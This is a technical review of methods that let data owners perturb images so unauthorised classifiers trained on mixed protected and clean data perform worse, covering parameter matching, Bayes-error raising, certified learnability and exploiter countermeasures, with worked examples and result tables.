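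The function $g$ changes every label to the next class. In CIFAR-10, the owner's bird images are labelled "cat", its cat images are labelled "deer", and images in the last class get the label of the first. The 2025 version uses random wrong labels instead. The owner uses these labels only in the simulation and publishes its images with the correct ones.

Yu and Sakuma mention other destinations, such as a network with random parameters. Such a network performs badly, but no exploiter would end up with one after training on clean images. The chosen destination is a network that has been trained on clean images with correct labels, so a training run that includes clean data can lead to it.

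The destination model performs badly only if enough of its labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly when 40% of its labels were wrong, but only 3.3% when 60% were. Accuracy probably falls so suddenly because the network learns whichever label is most common for each kind of picture. Most bird pictures are still labelled "bird" when 40% of labels are wrong, but most are labelled "cat" when 60% are. Yu and Sakuma conclude that their method needs a protection ratio of at least 40%, but if this explanation is right, the turning point is nearer to half.

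Yu and Sakuma believe this design avoids the conflict, because the owner no longer maximises the loss that training minimises. The design does give the owner a more realistic target, but the exploiter's training still pulls the model towards correct answers on clean images, and the perturbations still have to overcome that pull.

### The algorithm step by step

This version is still too costly to solve exactly, so Yu and Sakuma update the perturbations during a single training run of a surrogate model, usually a small convolutional network with three layers. The procedure has seven steps:

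1. Give each of the owner's images a starting perturbation, and start the surrogate with parameters $\theta_0$.
2. At training step $t$, draw a batch of proxy clean images and a batch of the owner's images with their current perturbations.
3. From the current parameters $\theta_t$, take one training step on both batches with the correct labels. Call the result $\theta_{t+1}$.
4. Return to $\theta_t$ and take an alternative step. Use the same clean batch, but take the owner's images without perturbations and with the wrong labels. Call the result $\theta'_{t+1}$.
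5. Measure how far apart the two results are.
6. Move every pixel of the perturbations by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces this distance. Trim any change that exceeds the perturbation budget and any pixel that leaves the valid range. Do this a set number of times.
7. Continue from $\theta_{t+1}$ with new batches. When the run ends, publish the images with their final perturbations.

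The distance in step 5 is

$$d=\frac{\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta'_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two results, and the denominator is the squared length of the step on protected data. Parameters change less and less as training goes on, so without the division the distance would shrink to almost nothing, and the later part of the run would have little influence on the perturbations.

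At each step, the algorithm calculates where training on the wrong labels would move the current surrogate, then adjusts the protected images so that training on them moves it to nearly the same place. This loop does not use the finished destination model.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same starting parameters and the same clean batch, which leads to a result that Yu and Sakuma do not discuss. Write $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient on the owner's batch. Subtracting one step from the other gives

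$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta'_{t+1}=-\eta\big[\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x+\delta),y)-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_t}(x),g(y))\big].$$

The gradient on the proxy clean images has cancelled out. The remaining terms compare a protected bird labelled "bird" with an ordinary bird labelled "cat". A perturbation succeeds if training on the protected picture changes the network as a mislabelled picture would, which should often oppose the effect of training on the clean images. The proxy data still helps determine which parameters the surrogate passes through, and it also affects the denominator, but its direct influence on each update is smaller than it appears from the objective.

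### One update worked by hand

A model with two weights is small enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each pixel by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. The score should be 1 for a bird and −1 for anything else. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient is the error multiplied by the image.

In this example, the weights start at $(1, 0)$, the perturbation starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The owner has a picture of a bird with pixels $(0.5, 0.5)$. The proxy clean image shows something else and has pixels $(0, 1)$.

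- The bird scores 0.5, so its error is −0.5 and its gradient is $(-0.25, -0.25)$.
- The clean image scores 0 and should score −1, so its error is 1 and its gradient is $(0, 1)$.
- The two gradients add up to $(-0.25, 0.75)$. A step in the opposite direction moves the weights to $(1.025, -0.075)$.
- With the wrong label, the bird should score −1, so its error is 1.5 and its gradient is $(0.75, 0.75)$. With the clean gradient added, the step moves the weights to $(0.925, -0.175)$.

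The results differ by $(0.1, 0.1)$, a squared distance of 0.02. The protected step moved the weights by $(0.025, -0.075)$, a squared length of 0.00625. Dividing 0.02 by 0.00625 gives $d=3.2$.

Differentiating $d$ shows that it falls if the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. With a pixel step of 0.06, the first update makes the perturbation $(0.06, -0.06)$. Another update in the same direction would make it $(0.12, -0.12)$, but the budget limits each pixel's change to 0.1, roughly 25/255, so it becomes $(0.10, -0.10)$.

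| | No perturbation | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0, 0) | (0.06, −0.06) | (0.10, −0.10) |
| Weights after the protected step | (1.025, −0.075) | (1.025, −0.081) | (1.024, −0.084) |
| Weights after the wrong-label step | (0.925, −0.175) | (0.925, −0.175) | (0.925, −0.175) |
| Squared distance between them | 0.0200 | 0.0188 | 0.0181 |
| Squared length of the protected step | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
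| Normalised distance $d$ | 3.20 | 2.65 | 2.37 |

Each perturbation has very little effect in a single training step. After a step on the unperturbed bird, the model gives that picture a score of 0.475. After a step on the perturbed version instead, it gives the clean picture 0.470. Training with the wrong label would have lowered the score to 0.375, so the perturbation has about a twentieth of that effect. The method depends on these small effects adding up over thousands of steps.

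The example also shows that a lower normalised distance $d$ doesn't always mean the model has come much closer to its destination. Here $d$ fell by 26%, but the squared distance between the two sets of weights fell by only about 10%. The rest of the improvement came from the denominator, which grew because the perturbation made the protected step longer. The same could happen in a deep network.

### Where the method comes from

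In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had already optimised poisons through simulated training. They wanted a model to misclassify one chosen image, such as a particular parrot, and otherwise work normally. Their method simulates two training steps on a mixture of poisoned and clean images, measures the error on the chosen image, and works backwards through both steps to improve the poisons. Simulating only two steps keeps the computation manageable and avoids the numerical errors that build up in longer simulations. Poisons made against one surrogate failed against newly initialised networks, so they averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages of training.

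Their goal was more compatible with clean data because a model can classify all its clean training images correctly and still get one parrot wrong. An owner who wants to damage accuracy on every kind of image can't rely on this. Yu and Sakuma also look only one step ahead and use a single surrogate, so it is more important to test whether their perturbations work on other networks.

The normalised distance comes from 2022 work by Cazenavette and colleagues on *dataset distillation*, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images. Their technique, trajectory matching, adjusts those images until training on them moves a network's parameters along nearly the same path as training on the full set. Yu and Sakuma use a similar comparison to make good data act like mislabelled data.

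Earlier work has also studied poisoning a model towards chosen parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) includes 2023 work with Kamath and Yu on how much poisoned data an attacker needs to reach a given set of parameters. Parameter matching includes no such calculation, so the data owner chooses target parameters and tries to move the model towards them without first establishing that perturbations within the budget can reach them.

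### Results on four datasets

Yu and Sakuma tested parameter matching on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They gave both their method and the older ones a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual one, because none of them worked well enough on mixtures at 8/255. The exploiter trained a ResNet-18, except on SVHN, where it trained the same kind of small network as the surrogate.

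In the version of the test that Yu and Sakuma call full knowledge, the owner could see the exploiter's actual clean images and optimise against them. In the more realistic version, the owner had only proxy clean data. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over ten runs. In the rows for older methods, each figure comes from whichever of up to six methods protected best at that ratio.

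| Dataset and accuracy with all data clean | Protection | 40% protected | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 96.1% | Best older method | 91.7 | 90.1 | 87.5 | 6.4 |
| | Parameter matching, full knowledge | 85.4 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 22.5 |
| | Parameter matching, proxy data | 84.2 | 78.5 | 69.2 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 94.1% | Best older method | 91.9 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 8.2 |
| | Parameter matching, full knowledge | 80.5 | 72.3 | 61.5 | 18.9 |
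| | Parameter matching, proxy data | 82.8 | 74.9 | 58.7 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 77.4% | Best older method | 73.2 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 3.0 |
| | Parameter matching, full knowledge | 68.1 | 58.2 | 38.2 | 10.2 |
| | Parameter matching, proxy data | 64.9 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet subset, 62.1% | Best older method | 59.8 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 9.2 |
| | Parameter matching, full knowledge | 54.9 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
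| | Parameter matching, proxy data | 55.1 | 48.6 | 42.3 | 22.5 |

The 2025 version reports stronger protection on CIFAR-10 with proxy data at the lower ratios. The exploiter's accuracy is 72.0% at a ratio of 40%, 64.1% at 60% and 60.2% at 80%.

In every mixture, parameter matching made the exploiter's model less accurate than any older method did. The accuracy gap was smallest on the ImageNet subset at 40%, where it was just under five points, and was nearly 28 points on CIFAR-10 at 80%. When every image was protected, the best older methods did better on all four datasets, so an owner who expects the exploiter to have no clean data has no reason to use parameter matching.

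The exploiter's models do not get very close to the destination. At a ratio of 60% on CIFAR-10, the destination model has an accuracy of 3.3%, but the exploiter's model reaches 74.9% when the owner uses proxy data and 72.3% even when the owner has full knowledge. At 40%, the exploiter's model is less accurate than the destination, at 80.5% or 82.8% compared with 87.3%. This is unexpected, because Yu and Sakuma treat the destination's accuracy as an approximate floor for what their method can achieve. The perturbations must also lower accuracy in some way that the distance to the destination does not measure.

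Yu and Sakuma conclude that proxy data works about as well as full knowledge. On CIFAR-10, the exploiter's accuracy differs by at most three points between the two in every mixture. But on CIFAR-100 at 60%, proxy data protected the images better, leaving the exploiter with 48.8% accuracy, compared with 58.2% under full knowledge. Knowing less about the exploiter should not help the owner, so a more likely reason for the gap is that the exploiter had fewer clean images in the proxy experiment.

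### How many clean images did the exploiter have?

Yu and Sakuma simulated an owner with proxy data by dividing each dataset into three parts: the data the owner protects, the owner's proxy data, and the exploiter's extra clean data. The owner cannot know how much clean data the exploiter has, so Yu and Sakuma made the proxy part the same size as the protected part.

The proxy images never reach the exploiter, which makes its training set smaller. Suppose that the three parts use all $N$ images and that $\alpha$ is the protection ratio in the exploiter's training set. The number of protected images is then $N\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and the number of clean images left for the exploiter is

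$$N\,\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

At a ratio of 80%, this leaves the exploiter with about 5,556 clean CIFAR-10 images. The reference accuracy of 94.1% is the same at every ratio, so it is not a baseline for training on those 5,556 images alone.

Other experiments provide approximate baselines. Huang and colleagues, who introduced error-minimising noise, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 data and reached 84.30% accuracy with 10,000 images and 89.77% with 20,000. In experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, training on 5,000 clean images alone gave accuracies from about 69% to 83%.

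| Protection ratio | Exploiter's clean images | Clean-only accuracy elsewhere | Parameter matching, 2024 version | Parameter matching, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21,429 | 89.77% with 20,000 images | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| 60% | 12,500 | 84.30% with 10,000 images | 74.9% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 5,556 | 69% to 83% with 5,000 images | 58.7% | 60.2% |

The counts assume the same split in both versions. Each baseline comes from slightly fewer images than the exploiter had, so it probably underestimates what the exploiter could have reached alone.

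With 80% of the data protected, the accuracy in the 2024 version is 35 points below the 94.1% reference. The lack of clean data could account for between 11 and 25 of those points. Parameter matching still leaves the exploiter at least ten points below the lowest approximate baseline, so the protected data itself seems to reduce accuracy, though by far less than the 35-point gap suggests.

On CIFAR-100 the evidence of harm is much weaker. The same split at 80% leaves the exploiter with about 56 clean images per class, compared with 500 in the full dataset. A model trained on so few would fall far short of 77.4% even without the protected images, so the 46.4% figure for proxy data does not by itself show that those images did any harm.

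The full-knowledge experiments give a better test because they divide the dataset into only two parts. At a ratio of 80%, the exploiter has 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the same number that Huang and colleagues used to reach 84.30% accuracy. Parameter matching reduced accuracy to 61.5%, about 23 points less. The gap is about 17 points at a ratio of 60% and 12 points at 40%.

These baselines come from different training set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. In Yu and Sakuma's own runs at 80%, every older method left the exploiter with at least 86.4% accuracy, so their set-up could produce a good model from a mixture. Parameter matching therefore appears to make a mixed training set clearly worse than its clean part, which none of the protections tested at the usual budget did. Training on the clean part alone in the same set-up would settle whether it does.

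### The scores of the older methods

The comparison with older methods is also complicated by differences in the published results for error-minimising noise. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a protection ratio of 80%, Yu and Sakuma report 90.9% accuracy, Huang and colleagues report 86.85%, and Liu and colleagues report 82.15%.

The perturbation budget can't easily explain this. Yu and Sakuma allowed changes of up to 25/255, while the others allowed 8/255, so Yu and Sakuma's protection should have been at least as strong, yet the exploiter did best in their experiments. The training set-ups also differed. Yu and Sakuma used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.01, while Liu and colleagues started with a rate of 0.1 and gradually lowered it.

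The difference is larger for the robust version of error-minimising noise. At a ratio of 80%, Liu and colleagues found 79.80% accuracy, while Yu and Sakuma found 93.8%, almost the 94.1% that their model reached with clean data alone. If the training set were split into protected and clean images at that ratio, only 10,000 images would be clean. Either the network learned nearly as much from the protected images as it would have from clean ones, or the runs contained more clean data than the ratio implies.

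These disagreements, which reach 14 points, give a rough idea of how far results can move for reasons unrelated to the protection. Parameter matching's lead on CIFAR-10 at 80% is about twice that, so it is probably real. Its lead at 40% is about nine points on CIFAR-10 and five on the ImageNet subset, both within the range of the disagreements. The comparison at 40% needs to be repeated independently before an owner relies on it.

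### Does it work on other networks?

Yu and Sakuma tested three surrogates against four networks on CIFAR-10, with proxy data for the owner. At a protection ratio of 80%, the exploiter's accuracy was as follows:

| Owner's surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 58.7 | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 71.7 | 65.9 | 64.5 | 84.7 |
| VGG-11 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 84.2 |
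| Reference without protection | 94.1 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 95.2 |

The smallest surrogate gave the best protection in every column. It beat a ResNet-18 surrogate by 13 points even when the exploiter also trained a ResNet-18. Yu and Sakuma suspect that perturbations can bring two networks closer together more easily when there are fewer parameters to match, so they recommend a simple surrogate.

The small network was not always the best surrogate at lower protection ratios. With 40% of the data protected and a ResNet-50 as the exploiter's model, the small network left the exploiter with 87.9% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 surrogate reduced this to 81.4%.

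A poor choice of surrogate can remove most of the protection. Perturbations made with a ResNet-18 or a VGG left DenseNet-121's accuracy between 84.2% and 89.7% at all three ratios. At a ratio of 80%, the exploiter has so little clean data that an accuracy of 84% is no lower than expected from training on the clean images alone. The three-layer surrogate worked against all four models, but all four are convolutional, so these results provide little evidence about other designs.

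### What if the proxy data does not match?

Yu and Sakuma tested one kind of mismatch between the owner's simulated training set and the exploiter's real one, the share of images that are protected. The simulated set was always half protected images and half proxy images, while the protected share of the exploiter's set ranged from 40% to 80%. The method worked across that range, which suggests that the owner does not need to guess the exact amount of clean data.

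The proxy images and the exploiter's clean images came from the same dataset, so the effect of a mismatch in the kind of data remains untested. Real collections differ more. For example, a platform might use its users' holiday snapshots as proxy data while the exploiter has professional photographs of the same kinds of object.

The closest evidence comes from work on error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class with a similar-looking ImageNet class, and added the noise to CIFAR-10. Three different networks trained on the fully protected dataset reached only about 10% accuracy. Perturbations can therefore work on data that differs from the data used to make them. But this noise only has to give the network an easy shortcut, and the unauthorised trainer in that experiment had no clean images.

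Parameter matching may depend more on how closely the proxy data resemble the exploiter's clean data. Each perturbation has to imitate a mislabelled image at the parameters the exploiter's model passes through during training, and different clean images would change those parameters. However, the proxy gradient cancels from the main comparison at every step, so the exact images may matter less. One could test this directly by making perturbations with CIFAR-10 proxy data and giving the exploiter ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

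Even with well-matched proxy data, the owner needs to supply at least 40% of the exploiter's training set. A large platform might supply that much if the exploiter relies heavily on its data, but one person's photographs will be a tiny part of a scraped collection.

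## Can protection be guaranteed whatever the exploiter trains?

Parameter matching lowered accuracy on the networks that Yu and Sakuma tried, but an owner can't test every network and training method that an exploiter might use. A mathematical guarantee would make such testing unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues look for one by trying to make the images so ambiguous that no classifier could do well on them, whatever its design.

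### Bayes error and how to estimate it

Even a perfect classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous data. If 30% of people with a certain test result are ill, the best guess for anyone with that result is "healthy", and it is wrong 30% of the time. *Bayes error* is the average rate of these unavoidable mistakes:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\big].$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an item $x$ belongs to class $c$. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, and no photograph occurs often enough to count its labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate them by a weighted vote among the other images, in which close neighbours count for more:

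$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=c}s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad s(x_j,x_i)=e^{-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The weight $s$ shrinks with distance, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The estimated Bayes error $\hat\beta$ is 1 minus the winning class's share of the vote, averaged over all the images.

In a small example, two cats lie at 0 and 1 on a line, two dogs lie at 3 and 4, and $\sigma=1$. A neighbour's weight is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3, and almost zero at distance 4.

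- For the cat at 0, the other cat has a weight of 0.607 and the two dogs together have 0.011, so "cat" wins with 98% of the vote.
- For the cat at 1, the other cat again has 0.607, but the dogs have 0.146, so "cat" wins with 81%.
- The dogs mirror the cats.

The average winning share is 0.893, which gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.107. Now suppose the owner moves the inner cat and the inner dog towards each other.

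| Inner cat and inner dog | Winning share at the outer points | Winning share at the inner points | Estimated Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 1 and 3 | 98% | 81% | 0.107 |
| At 1.25 and 2.75 | 95% | 57% | 0.240 |
| At 1.5 and 2.5 | 88% | 67%, for the wrong class | 0.226 |

The estimate is highest when the vote is evenly split, so moving the points too far lowers it again. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the best move for a point in a two-dimensional toy dataset was sometimes shorter than the budget allowed.

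Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate on two overlapping bell curves with a known Bayes error of 0.1427 and got 0.1426. Images are much harder because they have so many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value, but their bound on its error includes a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma^d}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A ResNet-18 normally describes an image with 512 numbers, so $d=512$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the term would be small only if $n$ were far larger than $2^{512}$. A larger $\sigma$ avoids this but increases the bound's other term, which is proportional to $\sigma^2$. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance that the estimate is close to the true value for images.

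### Raising the estimate

Zhang and colleagues raise the estimate by *projected gradient ascent*, which repeats four steps:

1. Turn every image into an *embedding*, the list of numbers with which a ResNet-18 describes it, and estimate the Bayes error from the distances between embeddings.
2. For each pixel, find the direction of change that would raise the estimate.
3. Move the pixels a short way in those directions.
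4. Trim any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this raised the estimate from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

Their main theorem is that, with small enough steps, the final estimate is at least as high as the original. A corollary extends this to mixtures, where some images must stay unchanged. In the example above, if only the inner cat can move, moving it from 1 to 1.25 still raises the estimate from 0.107 to 0.169.

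Both results are weaker than they sound, because "at least as high" includes no gain at all. An owner could get the same assurance without a theorem by keeping whichever version of the images, including the originals, has the highest estimate. The proof also has a gap. It relies on a lemma for functions whose gradient changes gradually, but shows only that the gradient stays below some maximum size. Where the vote is evenly split, the estimate has a sharp ridge, and a step from just below the ridge can land lower on the other side.

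An owner can work around the gap by keeping the best version. A harder problem is that a high estimate may not mean a bad model. Zhang and colleagues measure the estimate on perturbed images, whereas the owner wants the exploiter's model to fail on clean ones. In the last row of the table, the estimate has more than doubled. But if the original four positions are classified by a vote among the moved points, a clean cat at 1 is still labelled "cat" with 82% of the vote, and the other three positions also get the right label.

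An embedding can only lose information about an image, so the true Bayes error is at least as high for embeddings as for the pixels. Even if two classes overlap in the owner's embedding, a network with a different embedding may tell them apart.

### When does a mixture change the best decision?

Consider a clean image $x$ whose correct label is $a$, and a wrong label $b$. Let $p_{\text{clean}}(x,a)$ be how common clean images like $x$ with label $a$ are among all clean images, and define $p_{\text{prot}}$ in the same way for protected ones. If $\alpha$ is the protection ratio, the best guess for $x$ on the mixed training data changes from $a$ to $b$ when

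$$\alpha\big[p_{\text{prot}}(x,b)-p_{\text{prot}}(x,a)\big]>(1-\alpha)\big[p_{\text{clean}}(x,a)-p_{\text{clean}}(x,b)\big].$$

The protected images must therefore favour the wrong label more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as strongly as the clean images favour the right one. The same factor applies to opposing gradients in a single training step.

If "images like $x$" means images with nearly the same pixels, a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) is too small for this to happen. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes as the largest difference at any pixel. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found a minimum of 0.27 between classes in a sample of 10,000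 CIFAR-10 images, and the same in Tiny ImageNet. A protected image of a dog therefore stays far from every clean image of a cat, and a classifier that made the best use of the pixels would label the clean images correctly, however many protected ones the exploiter added.

But tiny changes can do great harm when the classes overlap. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an artificial example. Each item has one strong feature, which averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and many weak features, which average 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The owner changes each weak feature by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong class.

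With 40,000 weak features, the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier, is 1.3%. The owner's change keeps the two classes as far apart as before, so the Bayes error stays the same. Yet the best classifier for the protected data gets only 9.0% of clean items right. Protection can therefore succeed without raising the Bayes error.

Tao and colleagues do not calculate results for mixtures, but their example allows it. The table gives the accuracy on clean items of the best possible classifier for each mixture, assuming unlimited data.

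| Protection ratio | Accuracy on clean items |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7% |
| 20% | about 95% |
| 50% | 84.1% |
| 80% | about 64% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

At 50%, the weak features indicate the right class and the wrong class equally often, so the best classifier ignores them and uses only the strong one. In this example, adding protected data makes the model less accurate than training on the clean data alone, even though the exploiter trains perfectly. This is possible because the noise is so much larger than the perturbation that nobody could tell from an unlabelled item whether it was protected.

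Real photographs lie between these two cases. Their classes can be told apart from the pixels, but a change of 8/255 is often enough to make a trained network classify a dog as a cat. Whether a protected image interferes with clean ones therefore depends on which images the exploiter's network treats as similar. The network learns these similarities during training, partly from the clean images, so the owner cannot determine them in advance. Only experiments can show whether Zhang and colleagues' method works on a mixture of protected and clean images.

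### Experiments with half the images protected

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Unlike Yu and Sakuma, they included a baseline trained only on clean data in the same set-up.

| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
| Clean half, other half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
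| Clean half, other half with raised Bayes error | 69.68% |
| All images with error-minimising noise | 20.50% |
| All images with raised Bayes error | 28.12% |

Adding the protected half lowered the exploiter's accuracy by more than 21 percentage points. If this result holds, it meets the more demanding of an owner's two possible goals, because the protected data makes the model worse. Parameter matching's destination model did far better than the exploiter's model even with 40% of its labels wrong, whereas Zhang and colleagues left every label correct and changed the pixels only slightly.

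The half-protected case seems unusually good. The exploiter's accuracy there was 23 points lower than with error-minimising noise, but the average difference over all the ratios Zhang and colleagues tested was only eight points, so the advantage must be much smaller at most of the other ratios. Accuracy also fell at every ratio on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Four other networks reached between 18.14% and 30.54% with every CIFAR-10 image protected, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test on mixtures. They don't specify in the main text whether the owner knew the exploiter's clean images when making the perturbations. The corollary assumes that the owner did, since the estimate includes the images that stay fixed.

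Adversarial training weakened the protection, raising accuracy on the fully protected set from 28.12% to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is still about 21 points below ordinary training on clean data, but part of that gap arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 gave 84.97% accuracy, so the protection probably accounts for about ten points of the gap.

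The exploiter even has a guarantee of its own. Tao and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\le R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat D).$$

The left side is a model's average loss on the clean data $D$. The right side is its average loss on the protected data $\hat D$ after the most harmful change to each image within the exploiter's budget. Each clean original is within that budget of its protected version, so a model that has low loss under every allowed change also has low loss on the originals. The result also holds for mixtures of protected and unprotected images, because an unprotected image is its own original. The exploiter's budget must be at least as large as the owner's, and the result helps the exploiter only if training can lower the right side, which is difficult in practice.

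### Conflicting evidence at 8/255

Yu and Sakuma concluded that a perturbation of 8/255 is too small to protect data that is mixed with clean data. They tested parameter matching with proxy clean data on CIFAR-10 at three perturbation budgets. Without protection, their model reached 94.2% accuracy.

| Perturbation budget | 20% protected | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
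| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

With image changes limited to 8/255, parameter matching has almost no effect even when 80% of the images are protected. Zhang and colleagues used it to lower accuracy to around 70% with about half of the images protected, but this requires changes three times as large.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different methods. Yu and Sakuma did not try to raise the Bayes error, so their failure at 8/255 doesn't prove that every method must fail there. But Zhang and colleagues' result also differs from those of all the other mixture experiments at that budget. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and *When Priors Backfire*, adding protected images never lowered accuracy to more than about three points below the clean-only baseline.

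A weak training set-up does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' models did about three points better than Liu and colleagues', both on the clean half alone and with error-minimising noise added. Moving images towards other classes in an embedding may interfere with clean data in a way that shortcuts do not, although targeted adversarial poisons also give images the features of another class and had no such effect in Liu and colleagues' mixtures.

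None of these comparisons includes the Bayes error method, so they neither confirm nor refute its result. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so others can check the result independently. The most useful check would repeat the half-protected experiment several times, with perturbations made from proxy clean data and a different network for the exploiter. An owner should not rely on the 69.68% figure until an independent group has confirmed it.

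### Certified learnability

Wang and colleagues try to put an upper limit on the clean accuracy that models trained on protected data could reach, rather than making the data ambiguous. They call this limit *certified learnability*.

The owner first trains a surrogate on the protected data. It then adds random noise to all the surrogate's parameters, measures the altered network's accuracy on clean images, and does this 1,000 times. The limit comes from near the top of the resulting list of accuracies. To cover random networks centred on a slightly different set of parameters, up to a distance $\eta$ from the surrogate's, the owner reads the list at the percentile

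$$\bar q=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $q$ is the required probability that the limit holds, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q=0.9$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1$, the owner takes the 99.4th percentile, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

Wang and colleagues also made perturbations designed to lower this limit. They optimised error-minimising noise against a surrogate whose parameters changed randomly, so that the noise would work on a group of similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the certified limit at $\eta=1$ was 13.72%, or 14.40% without an adjustment they made to compare methods. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so this looks like very strong protection.

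The limit applies only to networks drawn at random around the surrogate, and an exploiter doesn't choose parameters at random. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with this much noise a typical draw lies about 2,650 from the surrogate, measured in the same way as $\eta$. Most of the networks the owner samples therefore have very different parameters from the surrogate's, and unsurprisingly they classify images badly.

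Wang and colleagues argue that the certificate should still cover ordinary training. They trained ten networks on the protected data and found that the standard deviation of corresponding parameters across runs was only 0.01, well within the range of the noise. But the certificate allows for exceptions, and a network within that range could be one of them, because it can still be nothing like a typical random draw.

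In their own experiments, a network trained in the ordinary way on fully protected CIFAR-10 reached 11.62% accuracy. Further training on 20% of the clean images raised this to 72.37%, mostly through parameter changes no larger than $\eta=1$. A network first trained on error-minimising noise reached 78.55% after the same treatment, so the new perturbations offer some extra resistance, but accuracy still ends up far above the certified limit. An exploiter with that many clean images would do better to train a new network on those alone. Adversarial training on the protected data gave 85.03%, about the same as on clean data.

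The certificate doesn't cover mixtures of protected and clean data either, because Wang and colleagues train the surrogate only on protected data. An owner could instead centre the calculation on a surrogate trained on a mixture, but that surrogate would be fairly accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations work only when a large share of the data carries them. They present this as an advantage for authorised users, because a few protected images in a clean dataset won't disrupt training.

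## How can an exploiter use clean data to detect or remove the protection?

An exploiter can weaken many protections without any clean data. Liu and colleagues tested several ordinary countermeasures on fully protected CIFAR-10. Turning the training images grey raised accuracy under error-minimising noise from 24.82% to 89.15%, but accuracy was only 9.61% under SEP and 17.01% under PIL. Saving the images as JPEG files at a quality of 10 out of 100, which discards most of their fine detail, brought accuracy to between 74.64% and 83.35% under all eight methods. Adversarial training with changes of 4/255 brought accuracy under PIL to 83.36%. But these treatments also lower the accuracy of a model trained on clean images, from 91.45% to 83.90% with the same compression and to 86.41% with the same adversarial training. Such countermeasures also do little against parameter matching. Yu and Sakuma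 protected 80% of the data and report 60.2% accuracy with no countermeasure, 63.4% with adversarial training and 67.1% with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Another technique, which stops a model from using the most predictive simple features, lowered accuracy to 47.2%.

An exploiter with clean data has better options. It can learn what the perturbations look like and remove them with little damage to the picture (a form of *purification*), or it can find the protected data and discard it.

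### Learning to reverse a protection tool

Few people write their own protection software. Exploiters can download the same programs that artists use, such as Glaze and Nightshade, which together have more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed project page.

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how an exploiter can use this access. Suppose the exploiter has scraped a large protected collection and also holds a few unprotected pictures of the same kind. These might be pictures from before the owner began using protection, other guests' photographs from a party, or snapshots of paintings in a gallery. The exploiter runs these pictures through the public tool to get a protected copy of each, then trains a model on the pairs to turn protected pictures back into clean ones. It then applies that model to the whole protected collection.

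This is protection leakage. The exploiter does not need to know how the tool works, and none of its pairs need to come from the collection it wants to clean.

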